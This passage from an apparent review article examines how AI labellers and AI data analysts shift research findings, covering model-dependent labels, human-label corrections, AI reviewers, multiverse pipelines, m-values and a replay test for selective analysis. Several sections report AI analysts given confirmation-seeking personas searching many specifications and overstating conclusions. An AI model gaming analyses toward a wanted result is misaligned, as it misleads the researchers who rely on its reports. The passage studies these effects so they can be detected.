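Much of the variation in uncertainty scores came from the choice of model, but the scores from all seven models led to the same conclusion, that share prices fell after calls with more uncertainty. Some models scored nearly every call higher than others did, and a constant difference does not change a regression's slope. The estimated size of the effect still varied almost threefold.

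No measure had significant effects in both directions. Boustanifar and Mansouri warn that three researchers could report a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect for the same measure, but this is true only if estimates that are not statistically significant are counted. For climate risk and management clarity, most estimates were close to zero, and the practical danger is that one researcher in seven publishes an effect that the other six would not have found.

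The models miscounted words when calculating the specificity ratio, which should have been the easiest measure. The prompt told them to count names, places, dates, sums of money and similar items, and to divide by the number of words. Their word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than double it. Using the true word count, which ordinary code can calculate, raised agreement from an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.47.

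Political risk produced a different failure. Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen scored it as exactly zero in more than 99% of the calls. In one call, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed the effect of import tariffs, and GPT-4o-mini gave a score of 0.75. Qwen gave zero, although its justification mentioned the same discussion. Boustanifar and Mansouri attribute this to different implicit definitions of political risk. But their prompt lists tariffs as an example of it, so Qwen's score looks more like a mistake than a defensible reading.

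The models' own confidence doesn't reveal such cases. When both models in a pair were relatively confident, the average correlation was slightly lower, at 0.48.

### Wrong conclusions in 37 labelling tasks

These studies show how far results can move, but two reanalyses and one set of earnings calls are too few to show how often a conclusion changes. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) was the largest early test of how often this happens. It collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, such as classifying the ideology of election manifestos, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels with several prompts per task. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, and compared each result with the one from human labels on the same texts.

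| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Significant effect with the wrong sign | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels show a significant difference and one for those where they don't. The smallest models' labels were therefore hardly better than random ones. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect size was off by 41% on average.

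Errors were most common when the result from human labels was close to the significance threshold, but they also occurred far from it. More accurate labels helped, but in one task Baumann and colleagues found a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion even with an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 93%. Prompt wording explained very little of the variation in errors.

A dishonest researcher could choose whichever model and prompt gave the desired result. Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result this way for 94% of the hypotheses with no true difference, and for 70% using only the seven best models.

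Two design choices limit what can be concluded from the error rates. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, then treated the remaining human labels as correct. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that contained some keyword with texts that didn't, which may not resemble the comparisons researchers care about.

### Newer models

The models in that test are now old, and no experiment of that size has tested recent ones. The smaller studies from 2026 suggest that newer models agree more but can still distort an estimate.

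Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of their calls with newer OpenAI and Google models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The correlation between the two companies' models' scores hardly changed for sentiment (0.91 to 0.92), rose a little for management clarity (0.68 to 0.73) and rose most for the specificity ratio (0.37 to 0.61), partly because the newer models count words better.

Agreement between models can be misleading, however. For *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) had GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-mini and recent Gemma, Llama and Mistral models label three political datasets, each with and without examples in the prompt. One dataset was tweets by members of the US Congress, and by the human labels, Republicans' tweets were slightly less uncivil than Democrats'. All ten combinations of model and prompt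 gave the opposite result, which was statistically significant in eight of them. Checking the result with a second model, or with all five, would have given a researcher false confidence. The models' errors overlapped about four times as much as independent errors would. Human coders may have political leanings of their own, so their result could be wrong, but the models' labels clearly don't measure the same thing as theirs.

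RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had trained on human labels for this task, came close to the human estimate. In the other two datasets, on political threats and attack advertisements, the best recent models also came close, while several others overstated the effect.

Other false effects appear with one model but not another. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested 20 models on two tasks in which there was no real effect to find. In one, the models had to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. In about 73% of cases, a prompt and settings that produced a false effect with one model did not produce one with the next model released. The threshold for a false effect was low, though. In the other task, which compared 100 pairs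 of food diaries, three pairs could determine whether a result counted as a false effect.

Errors can become related to the explanatory variable when a model fills gaps in a text with information from its training. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested how models label texts that lack the necessary evidence. The labels of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted with outside cues, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed none of the ten effects tested. If the cue is a politician's name and the study compares parties, such errors will look like a difference between the parties.

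### Correcting with human labels

A researcher can estimate the bias by having people label a random subsample of the texts. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected effect = effect from the model's labels on all texts + (effect from human labels − effect from the model's labels, both on the subsample).

Suppose the chain of shops has someone read and label 100 of its 1,000 comments, 50 from each group. On average, this subsample will show that the effect estimated from A's labels is 16 points too low, and adding 16 to −6 gives the true +10. The same correction lowers B's +26 to +10. The choice of model no longer affects the estimate on average, but it can still affect the precision.

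| Labels used | Average estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's labels, uncorrected | −6 | −11 to −1 |
| A's labels, corrected with 100 human labels | +10 | −2 to +22 |
| 100 human labels alone | +10 | −9 to +29 |
| A's labels, corrected with 200 human labels | +10 | +1 to +19 |
| 1,000 human labels | +10 | +4 to +16 |

With 100 human labels, the correction removes A's false finding but can't establish the true one. The subsample also has to be random, because if the reader checks only the comments that look difficult, the errors in them won't represent those in the rest.

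More refined versions include prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of only the most likely label, can make these corrections more precise.

When Baumann and colleagues simply mixed human and model labels in their own tasks, 30 to 38% of the hypotheses with no true difference gave a false positive. One correction method lowered this rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only the human labels gave the lowest overall risk of error, about 20%.

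Adding a model's labels to human labels can make an estimate less precise. In the simple version above, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the human labels alone only if the model's errors vary less than the true labels do. A model that is often wrong adds more noise than information. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used human labels for 10% of the congressional tweets. With those labels alone, the 95% interval was 0.25 wide. When they used the same labels to correct the model-based estimate, the interval was 0.30 wide with the best combination of model and prompt and 0.46 with the worst.

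They got the interval back to about that width by combining three models' labels, weighted by how well each model predicted the human labels. However, they calculated the weights from a separate half of the dataset that people had already labelled in full, which a researcher with a small budget wouldn't have.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that requires three or more imperfect labellers but no human labels. That would remove most of the cost, but it may not help when the labellers share an error, as all five models did on the congressional tweets.

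## Whether fixed plans, review and shared examples remove the differences

Researchers can use human labels to correct a model's labels because each text has a label to check against. A whole analysis seldom has such an answer, so researchers usually try to control how analysts work. They fix a plan in advance, have someone review the analysis, or show analysts examples of good work. With AI analysts, a detailed plan made results more similar, but review barely reduced the differences between them. Shared examples produced a lot of agreement on some questions, but mostly because analysts copied the examples.

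### What a fixed plan settles

A plan can fix the estimand, the data preparation or the whole specification. In the shop example, each rule excludes some of the four estimates and allows the others.

| What the plan fixes | Estimates still possible (£000 a week) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | +4.0, −3.5, −10.0, −17.5 | 21.5 |
| keep branch E | −3.5, −17.5 | 14.0 |
| drop branch E | +4.0, −10.0 | 14.0 |
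| compare pounds | +4.0, −3.5 | 7.5 |
| compare per cent | −10.0, −17.5 | 7.5 |
| both choices | one estimate | 0 |

Suppose the chain defines the estimand as the average effect on takings in the five branches that received the new layout. Branch E then stays in the analysis unless its figure is wrong. But the estimate could still be −3.5 or −17.5, because the estimand doesn't settle what those branches would have taken under the old layout. A rule to drop E also leaves two possible estimates, with opposite signs. Analysts will all get the same number only if the plan fixes both whether to include E and how to estimate takings under the old layout. They will then agree even if the plan is a bad one.

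Evidence on the effect of data cleaning alone comes mainly from the human economists described earlier, whose estimates moved closer together when the organisers supplied cleaned data. For AI analysts, there is more evidence on the effect of fixing the estimand. Bertran and colleagues fixed it in every run, yet estimates from the election surveys still ranged from negative to positive.

Analysts with opposite beliefs about immigration still diverged when Miao and colleagues fixed the estimand, including the measure of immigration. The choice of measure had the largest effect on results in the original experiment. Among the regressions logged there, using the stock of immigrants cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, with other choices held equal, while using the flow multiplied them by 5.3.

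Without that fork, the analysts could still choose the countries, years, control variables and type of regression. Some of these choices had much weaker effects in the original experiment. Pooling all the countries, for example, multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 1.4, and comparing each country only with itself over time multiplied them by 0.75. But an analyst with 100 regressions can try many combinations of small effects. (All this concerns Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer models that ignored the same personas had no such gap for a plan to remove.)

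Fixing the whole specification should leave much less room for results to differ. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the specification documented by Pope and Pope, one of the human teams in the red-card project, and let them depart from it where they thought it needed changing. The estimates clustered around the team's own. The analysts had to make their own choices where the team's report left out a detail, but these didn't change the conclusion.

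This suggests that the team's description was complete enough for others to follow. The team could still be wrong, because another team's specification might produce an equally tight cluster around a different number, and nine of the 29 human teams had found no significant bias. The red-card data are also famous, so the models may have been trained on published estimates from them. Such a rerun is probably most useful when the estimates scatter, because the choices that cause the scatter are the ones the plan should have specified.

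If a model writes the plan, the choice of model still matters. In their project on ten published papers, Gao and Xiao had a model choose how to calculate p-values before anyone had seen an estimate. For paper H, a study with random assignment, Claude Opus 5 chose a test that redraws the assignment many times, which gives the published specification a p-value of 0.23. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from the regression's errors. With that method, the same specification is significant at the 0.05 level. Committing in advance kept both models from picking whichever method gave the better result, but whether the published finding was statistically significant still depended on which model chose the method.

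### Screening by an AI reviewer

Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 runs, of which 3,303 (67%) passed their AI reviewer. The reviewer was prompted to act as a critical referee for a leading journal. It read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output, and scored the analysis on points such as whether it targeted the right estimand and respected the study's design. Rejected runs were much more likely than those that passed to involve a search through specifications, an overstated conclusion or the wrong estimand.

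In fewer than 1% of runs, the analyst got the direction of the result backwards, for example by concluding that the hypothesis was supported when the estimate was in the opposite direction to the prediction. The reviewer missed some of these errors, so the researchers corrected them with a few lines of code that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction.

Screening also changes each model's share of the surviving results, because the rejection rate differed between models. Suppose a user starts with 100 runs from each of the four models and applies the rejection rates from this experiment.

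| Model | Share of runs before screening | Share after, neutral persona | Share after, strongly confirmation-seeking persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 22% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 25% | 22% | 9% |

Screening will shift the pooled result if the models tend to reach different verdicts. Suppose that, under the strongly confirmation-seeking persona, Haiku supports the hypothesis in 30% of runs, Qwen3 Coder in 80% and the other two models in 55%. Screening would then lower the pooled support rate from 55% to 48%, even if the reviewer favoured neither verdict within any model. Reporting each model separately avoids this.

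A different reviewer would leave a different mix. Some rejections may have occurred because the checklist called for two-sided p-values, while the confirmation-seeking prompts called for one-sided tests. Models also differ in what they rate as valid. In the ten-paper project, Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol gave opposite validity ratings to 17 of the 334 options that Gao and Xiao could match.

Review is still worth having because it catches mistakes. In the same project, a separate AI agent checked the code for each paper before anyone relied on the results. It found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. At least two of these mistakes would have produced plausible numbers. One program labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, and another ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, on data that the real effect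 had contaminated.

Correcting a fault can also change the conclusion. Paper A studies a policy that began on a single date, and one test compared the estimates at that date with those at 172 false dates. Code review showed that the data windows around many of the false dates included the true date. Moving the false dates further from the true one lowered the p-value for the median estimate from 0.09 to 0.035. The reason for the change was sound, but GPT-6 Astra later rejected this kind of test for the paper.

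### Sound analyses with opposite conclusions

Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review the analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that no model reviewed its own analyses. Another AI agent had first repaired faulty standard errors and similar problems. GPT-5.4 then read a summary of the chosen regression, about as detailed as one in a published paper, and decided whether the regression contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate.

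The review passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and repeating it gave almost the same rate. The pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas on any of the four questions, so bad work on one side doesn't explain why they disagreed.

People with doctoral-level training in statistics also checked 40 of the analyses. Three reviewers judged each one, without knowing that an AI had produced it or which persona it had. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 analyses (78%), but the average reviewer passed 69%, and reviewers often disagreed about which analyses were sound. Their agreement was 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

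A rough calculation from these figures suggests that two reviewers agreed on about 60% of the analyses. They would have agreed on 57% if each had passed 69% of them at random. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), compared with about 62% expected by chance, based on the published statistics. The human check therefore supports the claim that most of these analyses would pass review by most specialists, but it is weak evidence that any particular analysis is sound.

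More consistent reviewers would not have solved the main problem, because reviewers were looking for errors and the two camps could disagree without making any. The instructions sensibly told reviewers that choosing a different defensible measure, sample or model is not a mistake, so a reviewer should pass both the +4.0 and the −10.0 in the shop example. Human peer evaluation has the same limit. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, peers assessed whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate, but the results still differed widely.

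If a reviewer's verdict depends only on the specification an analyst reports, that specification is equally likely to pass whether the analyst planned it from the start or picked it from 100 specifications because of its result. The verdict therefore doesn't show how the analyst chose it.

An analyst who wants a significant result in either direction can probably find one that a reviewer would accept. Of the 4,392 immigration regressions that passed the AI review, 71% gave a negative estimate, and the central 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to +2.9.

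A reviewer needs a record of the search to detect selection. The reviewer that Bertran and colleagues used had the transcripts, which is probably one reason it rejected so many confirmation-seeking runs. But the runs it passed still supported the hypothesis much more often under the strongly confirmation-seeking persona than under the sceptical one. A transcript also covers only one run, so if a user repeats the task ten times and submits only the most favourable transcript, the reviewer doesn't see the other nine.

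### Revising after written reviews

In their trading experiment, Gao and Xiao used review to improve the analyses rather than filter them. In the second stage, each of the 150 analysts revised its work after receiving scores and written criticism from two AI reviewers, one running on Sonnet and one on Opus. In the third stage, each analyst read the five reports with the highest average scores and revised again. The table shows the interquartile range of the estimates after each stage, in percentage points a year.

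| Question | Working alone | After written reviews | After five examples | Change from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 | +134% |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 | −98% |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 | −43% |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 | 0% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 | +78% |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 | −80% |

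The written reviews left the spread almost unchanged, although the analysts did respond to them. Between the first two stages, 42% changed their measure, at least in name, and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. But the changes had no common direction. For market efficiency, 39% of analysts moved towards the median and 43% moved away. Across all six questions, 28% of estimates moved closer to the median and 36% moved away.

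This makes sense, because each analyst received different criticism and so had no reason to converge with the others. Some of the changes may not have come from the reviews. Every analyst received them, so the experiment can't show how much would have changed if the analysts had revised their work without them. The experiment also tested only one round of review with simple prompts, and Gao and Xiao note that a more elaborate harness might do better.

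Reviewers tended to give higher scores to analysts who measured trading volume in dollars, the more common choice. Among the third of reports with the highest scores on volume, the interquartile range of the estimates was 0.82 points, compared with 10.60 among the third with the lowest. A user who kept only the best-rated reports would have seen near agreement that volume had grown, and might not have learned that it had shrunk when measured in shares.

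### Copying from five examples

The five examples had a much larger effect than the reviews. In their summary, Gao and Xiao report that the examples cut the spread by 80 to 99% within groups of analysts who used the same kind of measure and whose estimates converged. For example, among analysts who measured volume in dollars, the interquartile range fell from 0.25 to 0.007 points. But the 80 to 99% figure excludes the groups that did not converge. Across all analysts, the spread fell on three questions, stayed the same on one and rose on two.

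The convergence on price impact came mainly from analysts switching to the majority method, which measures how far individual trades move the price. Four of the five examples used this method. The fifth used the Amihud ratio, which divides the size of a price change by the value traded. Of the 60 analysts who originally used the Amihud ratio, 58 switched, and nobody who started with the majority method abandoned it. The two methods measure different things, so the agreement does not show that the analysts who switched had been wrong.

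For volatility, the analysts copied the same technique and their estimates ended up further apart. The share who added separate terms for the unusual years 2020 and 2022 rose from 1% to 96%. With those terms, estimated volatility growth was about 0.2% a year in regressions on raw values and 1.2% in regressions on logarithms.

On market efficiency, the examples introduced a new difference in method. After reading them, 62 of the 87 analysts who had used autocorrelation switched to variance ratios. Some of them measured how far the ratio was from 1 in either direction and found almost no trend. Others kept the sign, as two of the examples did, and found an increase of about 5.5% a year.

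The results for trading volume are the strangest. Two examples counted shares, two counted dollars and one counted the number of trades.

| Measure of volume at first | Ended with dollars | Ended with shares | Ended with number of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| dollars (90 analysts) | 4 | 78 | 8 |
| shares (60 analysts) | 41 | 10 | 9 |

Only 14 of the 150 analysts kept their original measure. The changes were more systematic than the near-random shuffle Gao and Xiao describe, because an analyst's first measure helped predict its last one. Of the analysts that first counted shares, 68% ended up counting dollars, compared with 4% of those that first counted dollars. Perhaps many analysts treated an example with a different measure as a sign that their own was wrong.

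The interquartile range was the same before and after the swap, but the majority conclusion reversed. At first, 90 of the 150 analysts measured volume in dollars, which showed growth. At the end, 88 measured it in shares, which showed a decline, although neither the data nor the arguments for either measure had changed.

AI reviewers chose the shared examples by score. If the Opus reviewer preferred variance ratios, as the Opus analysts did, the examples would have spread that preference to all the analysts. Gao and Xiao acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

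The human finance teams went through a similar process that cut their spread by about half, and each stage contributed. Written comments therefore seem to have helped people more than they helped the AI analysts. Gao and Xiao suggest that people can judge whether a criticism applies to their work and make a limited change, while the AI analysts tended to revise wholesale. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different markets and shared only the question about efficiency, and because the human teams had a final stage in which they could update an estimate without writing new code.

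An experiment could test whether human or AI analysts learn from shared examples or copy them. It would give one group well-argued examples and another group weak ones, and tell both groups that their examples had received the highest scores. If both groups converged equally, the analysts would be following the ratings rather than the arguments.

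## How to report and correct for the choice of analysis

Researchers can show how much the choice between two defensible analyses matters, although plans and reviews can't settle it. They can run the defensible alternatives and report how many support the conclusion, or check where a finished result falls among the results of many other analyses of the same data. If they suspect that an AI analyst picked its analysis because of the result, they can rerun the analyst on other samples and adjust the p-value.

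### Listing the alternatives and running them

Gao and Xiao drew a practical lesson from their 150 trading analysts, which was that most of the extra runs rediscovered forks that earlier runs had already found. They therefore built a pipeline that lists the forks of a published paper once. It starts from the paper's data, code and main claim, and a different AI agent handles each step:

1. Reproduce the published estimate. If this fails, the process stops.
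2. List every plausible option for each analytic choice, including doubtful ones.
3. Rate each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and choose the method for calculating p-values before seeing any alternative estimate.
4. Run the combinations of valid options for the four to eight most important choices, usually 100 to 250 specifications.
5. Check the code, and send it back if there are serious errors.

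A valid option must measure what the paper's claim is about, suit the study's design and not duplicate another option. An option that changes the estimand stays on the list but doesn't count for or against the claim.

The pipeline reports the share of specifications that give an estimate with the same sign as the published one, and the share that also have p < 0.05. It also shows how much each analytic choice changes the second share. In one paper, 58% of specifications using the published definition of the outcome supported the conclusion, compared with 2% of those using an alternative definition. Accepting that paper's conclusion therefore depends on accepting its definition of the outcome.

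### Ten papers from a management journal

For ten papers, the agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 of them valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. They then ran 1,755 specifications.

| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Published sign and p < 0.05 | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | definition of the outcome |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | how to group data for standard errors |
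| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | how to group data for standard errors |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | how to calculate p-values |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | which cases have a recorded outcome |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | whether cases already treated can serve as controls |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | form of the treatment variable |
| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | form of the treatment variable |
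| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | data cleaning and p-values |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | how to calculate p-values |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | control for differing trends |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | a test on data from before the treatment |

The main result kept its direction in most specifications for every paper except E. Statistical significance was much less stable. Only D and F had a main result that stayed significant in more than half of the specifications.

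Paper C is a typical case. Its treatment applied to whole areas, but the authors calculated standard errors as if smaller units within each area were treated independently. Grouping the data by area raised the p-value of the published specification from below 0.001 to 0.15, while the typical estimate stayed at least as large as the published one.

The share of specifications that support a conclusion can overstate or understate the evidence for it. In paper J, 91 specifications supported the conclusion, but 90 of them also found an "effect" before the treatment had happened, so something other than the treatment probably produced it. In paper B, only 9% of specifications supported the conclusion, but that figure leaves out a separate comparison of cases just above and just below a selection threshold, which supported the conclusion fairly consistently.

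A low share can also come from a small sample. If an alternative specification makes the standard error 10% larger without changing the estimate, a p-value of 0.04 rises to about 0.06. This is a good reason to report sign and significance separately.

The pipeline also compared the papers' claims with their data. Five of the ten papers contained an explicit assurance that the data did not support. One paper stated that grouping the data by the level of treatment did not change the results, but every main specification lost significance when the agents did so. These ten papers can't show how common such problems are, because Gao and Xiao chose five of them deliberately and only five at random.

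### What another model leaves off the list

The list and the ratings both depend on the model. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the procedure, it gave 66% of the matched options the same rating as the first model did, ranging from 45% for paper I to 88% for paper B. These figures overstate how similar the two lists were, because Gao and Xiao counted only options that both models had proposed.

In the observed cases, leaving out a fork made the published conclusion look more robust. Paper I is the clearest example, because GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed the control for differing trends that removed most of the support in the Claude version. A conclusion could also look less robust if a model failed to list the options that favour it.

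Gao and Xiao recommend pooling the lists of several models. That would have added the missing control for paper I, but it would not have settled which method of calculating p-values was valid for papers A, D and H, where the models differed on this. For such papers, reporting the result under each method seems better than relying on one model's choice.

### 324 finance papers

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) applied a similar pipeline to 324 papers built on 13 natural experiments, such as a pilot scheme that changed the rules on short selling for some shares. The study took one main claim from each paper, and 306 of these claims included a direction for the effect. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 estimated 62,409 specifications. A specification counted as supporting a claim if its estimate had the published sign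 and p < 0.10.

On average, 68% of a claim's specifications had the published sign, but only 25% supported the claim. For 23% of the claims, none did.

The overall average support of 25% partly reflects differences in the data, not just analytic choices. The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers, and usually had to rebuild the dataset from current versions of the original databases or from substitutes. They reproduced 42% of the main estimates. Average support was 41% for the claims they reproduced and 14% for the others.

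A cleaner test is to take only the reproduced claims whose own specification the agents could identify, and see what happens as the analysis departs from that specification.

| Choices that differ from the published specification | Specifications that support the claim |
|---|---|
| none | 81% |
| one | 64% |
| three or more | 47% |

The first figure is below 100% because the agents recalculated the p-values using the method they had chosen for the whole set. Changing a single choice lowered support by 17 percentage points, a substantial drop for claims that had already passed a reproduction test.

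Screening the options explains little of the low support. For 251 claims, an agent restored the paper's own options wherever the screening had removed them, and average support rose only from 23% to 26%.

In 16% of the directional claims, one choice decided the result, meaning that the claim held in at least half of the specifications with one option and in at most a tenth of those with another. The agents also picked the four to six choices in each paper that most threatened its claim, and the authors had not discussed 42% of these choices.

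Gao and Xiao don't think a credible study has to hold up in every specification, because a true effect can lose significance when an analytic choice adds noise. If referees demanded that every check pass, authors might report only the checks that passed.

### Recovering forks that nobody listed

*ForkSCOPE* presents a way to search finished analyses for choices that a prepared list misses. A language model marks the lines in each script that contain a decision, then groups decisions that do the same thing in different words and treats each group as one option. It classifies two options as separate choices if one competent analyst could sensibly do both in the same script, and as alternatives at the same fork if not.

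The researchers applied this to the red-card question, using 204 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the experiment by Bertran and colleagues and 19 by human teams. The system built 317 forks with 777 options from 3,946 decisions. Most forks appeared in only a few analyses. Seventeen were contested and appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses.

ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of the eleven decision points that Bertran and colleagues had listed for these data. But 60% of the decision points that analysts reached most often in the new map were not on that list. Written reports are not a good substitute for code, because only about 64% of the AI analysts' decisions and 53% of the human teams' decisions could be recovered from them.

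The exact number of forks means little, because it ranged from 281 to 317 when the researchers repeated the final grouping on identical input. The common forks were much more stable. In one build, more than ten analyses reached each of 40 forks, and all 40 reappeared in a second, independent build.

The 17 contested forks predicted about 26% of the variance in the verdicts but only 3% of the variance in the estimated odds ratios. The method for calculating standard errors contributed most to predicting the verdicts. This fits the ten management papers, where choices about p-values changed conclusions more often than they changed the direction of an effect. The link is only a correlation, though, because nobody assigned the choices at random.

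ForkSCOPE can find a fork only if analysts in the collection chose differently. If it had started from the Codex analyses of trading volume, it could have found the choice of whether to count dollars only because one analysis did so. All 204 AI analyses in the red-card collection came from one model, so a wider collection might reveal forks that this one missed.

### Where a result lies among other analyses

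Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run on the same data. Let t be the reported result, such as an estimate or a z-statistic. Let L be the share of acceptable analyses that give t or less, and H the share that give t or more. Then

m = 2 × the smaller of L and H.

The m-value is based on different analyses of the same data, unlike a p-value, which is based on how the data could vary under a single analysis. The m-value involves no assumption that the effect is zero, so it can't replace a p-value.

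Suppose that, as in the earlier example, ten analysts study the shops, and four report +4.0, one −3.5, four −10.0 and one −17.5. A result of −17.5 has an m-value of 2 × 1/10 = 0.2, and a result of +4.0 has an m-value of 2 × 4/10 = 0.8. If ten more analysts join who have all learned to work in percentages and report −10.0, the m-value of +4.0 falls to 2 × 4/20 = 0.4, even though nothing about the shops or the analysis has changed.

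Miao and colleagues build the comparison set using a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. A model writes personas that are for, against or neutral on the question, and AI analysts with these personas log every regression they run. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced the 4,392 reviewed regressions described earlier. The estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

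The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 results reported by 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% were below 0.05, the excess of extreme results mentioned earlier. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 17% for the AI analysts. This larger excess could also reflect either selective reporting or sound methods that the AI analysts never tried.

A high m-value doesn't show that a conclusion is robust. On the immigration question, a team that reported z = −4 and a team that reported z = +2.5 would both have m-values above 0.05, even though their results were significant and contradicted each other. Wider disagreement makes it harder for any result to look unusual, so reports need to give the range alongside the m-value.

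### Does the comparison set depend on the model?

Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on which analyses are in the comparison set. Adding an extremely anti-immigration persona, for instance, could make a strongly negative result look ordinary. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the model, personas and prompts matter, and say researchers should report them with the m-value.

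They tested part of the objection by rebuilding the set with GPT-5.4 in Codex. The old and new m-values of the human results had a rank correlation of 0.93, and for 93% of those results both values fell on the same side of 0.05.

The rank correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a high value mostly shows that the two comparison sets have a similar centre. Suppose two symmetric sets share a centre, but one is twice as wide. Results further from the centre get lower m-values in both, so the rankings are identical and the correlation is 1. Yet many results that are extreme in the narrow set would be ordinary in the wide one.

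The 93% agreement on the 0.05 threshold is more informative. It is clearly better than chance, since 13.5% of the results in the original set were below the threshold, and two unrelated classifications with that rate would agree about 77% of the time. But the two sets disagreed on about 63 results, and the original set flagged only about 121. If both sets flagged the same number, switching models would replace roughly a quarter of the flagged results. That is good enough for describing the human results as a group, but not for accusing one team of reporting an extreme result.

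The rerun also kept the same personas, and GPT-5.4 followed them much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 had. Newer models that ignore such personas might produce a narrower range of results, which would make more human results look extreme, but nobody has tested this.

On other questions, the choice of model could matter far more. A claim that trading volume grew by 5.8% a year would have an m-value close to 1 among the 150 Claude estimates, because it is almost exactly their median. Only one of the 35 Codex estimates was that high, so the m-value among those would be 2 × 1/35, or about 0.06. Miao and colleagues reduce this risk by telling their analysts to vary their measures, but that helps only if the model comes up with the alternative.

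### Replaying the analyst

The m-value can't show whether an analyst chose its analysis because the result looked good. Gunsilius and colleagues test for this by using an advantage that AI analysts have over people, which is that a researcher can reset them and let them choose again. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports a p-value, u.
2. The researcher draws random subsamples, for example a tenth of the data each, and runs the agent's final code on all of them. A subsample is "favourable" if this gives a p-value of u or less.
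3. A fresh copy of the agent receives one of the subsamples with the original prompt and chooses its own analysis. The researcher repeats this for many subsamples of both kinds.
4. After committing to its choice, each copy compares it with the original analysis. The two match if they use the same statistical model and test the same hypothesis.

Let a1 be the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chose the original analysis again, and a0 the share of the other subsamples on which it did. The corrected p-value is

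u·a1 / (u·a1 + (1 − u)·a0).

Suppose the agent reported u = 0.03, and the replays gave a1 = 0.6 and a0 = 0.25. In 1,000 datasets with no effect, a valid test gives a p-value of 0.03 or less in 30, and the agent would report this analysis in 0.6 × 30 = 18 of those. It would also report it in 0.25 × 970 = 242.5 of the others. A reader would therefore see this analysis in 260.5 datasets, 18 of which have a p-value of 0.03 or less. The corrected p-value is 18/260.5, or about 0.069, so the result is no longer significant at 0.05.

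| Chosen again on favourable subsamples (a1) | Chosen again on the others (a0) | Reported p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.069 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.013 |

The reported p-value needs no correction if the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether or not it looks good. If the agent avoids the analysis when it looks good, the corrected p-value is lower than the reported one.

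The two shares are estimates, so the corrected value is uncertain. Gunsilius and colleagues used 40 favourable subsamples and 200 others in much of their testing. With those numbers, the corrected value of 0.069 would have a rough 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.10.

### How well the correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues report that the correction lowers high false-positive rates, such as the 54% to 98% in their simulated employment trials, to near the intended 5%. They did most of this testing with GPT-6-Luna, the model with the 98% rate.

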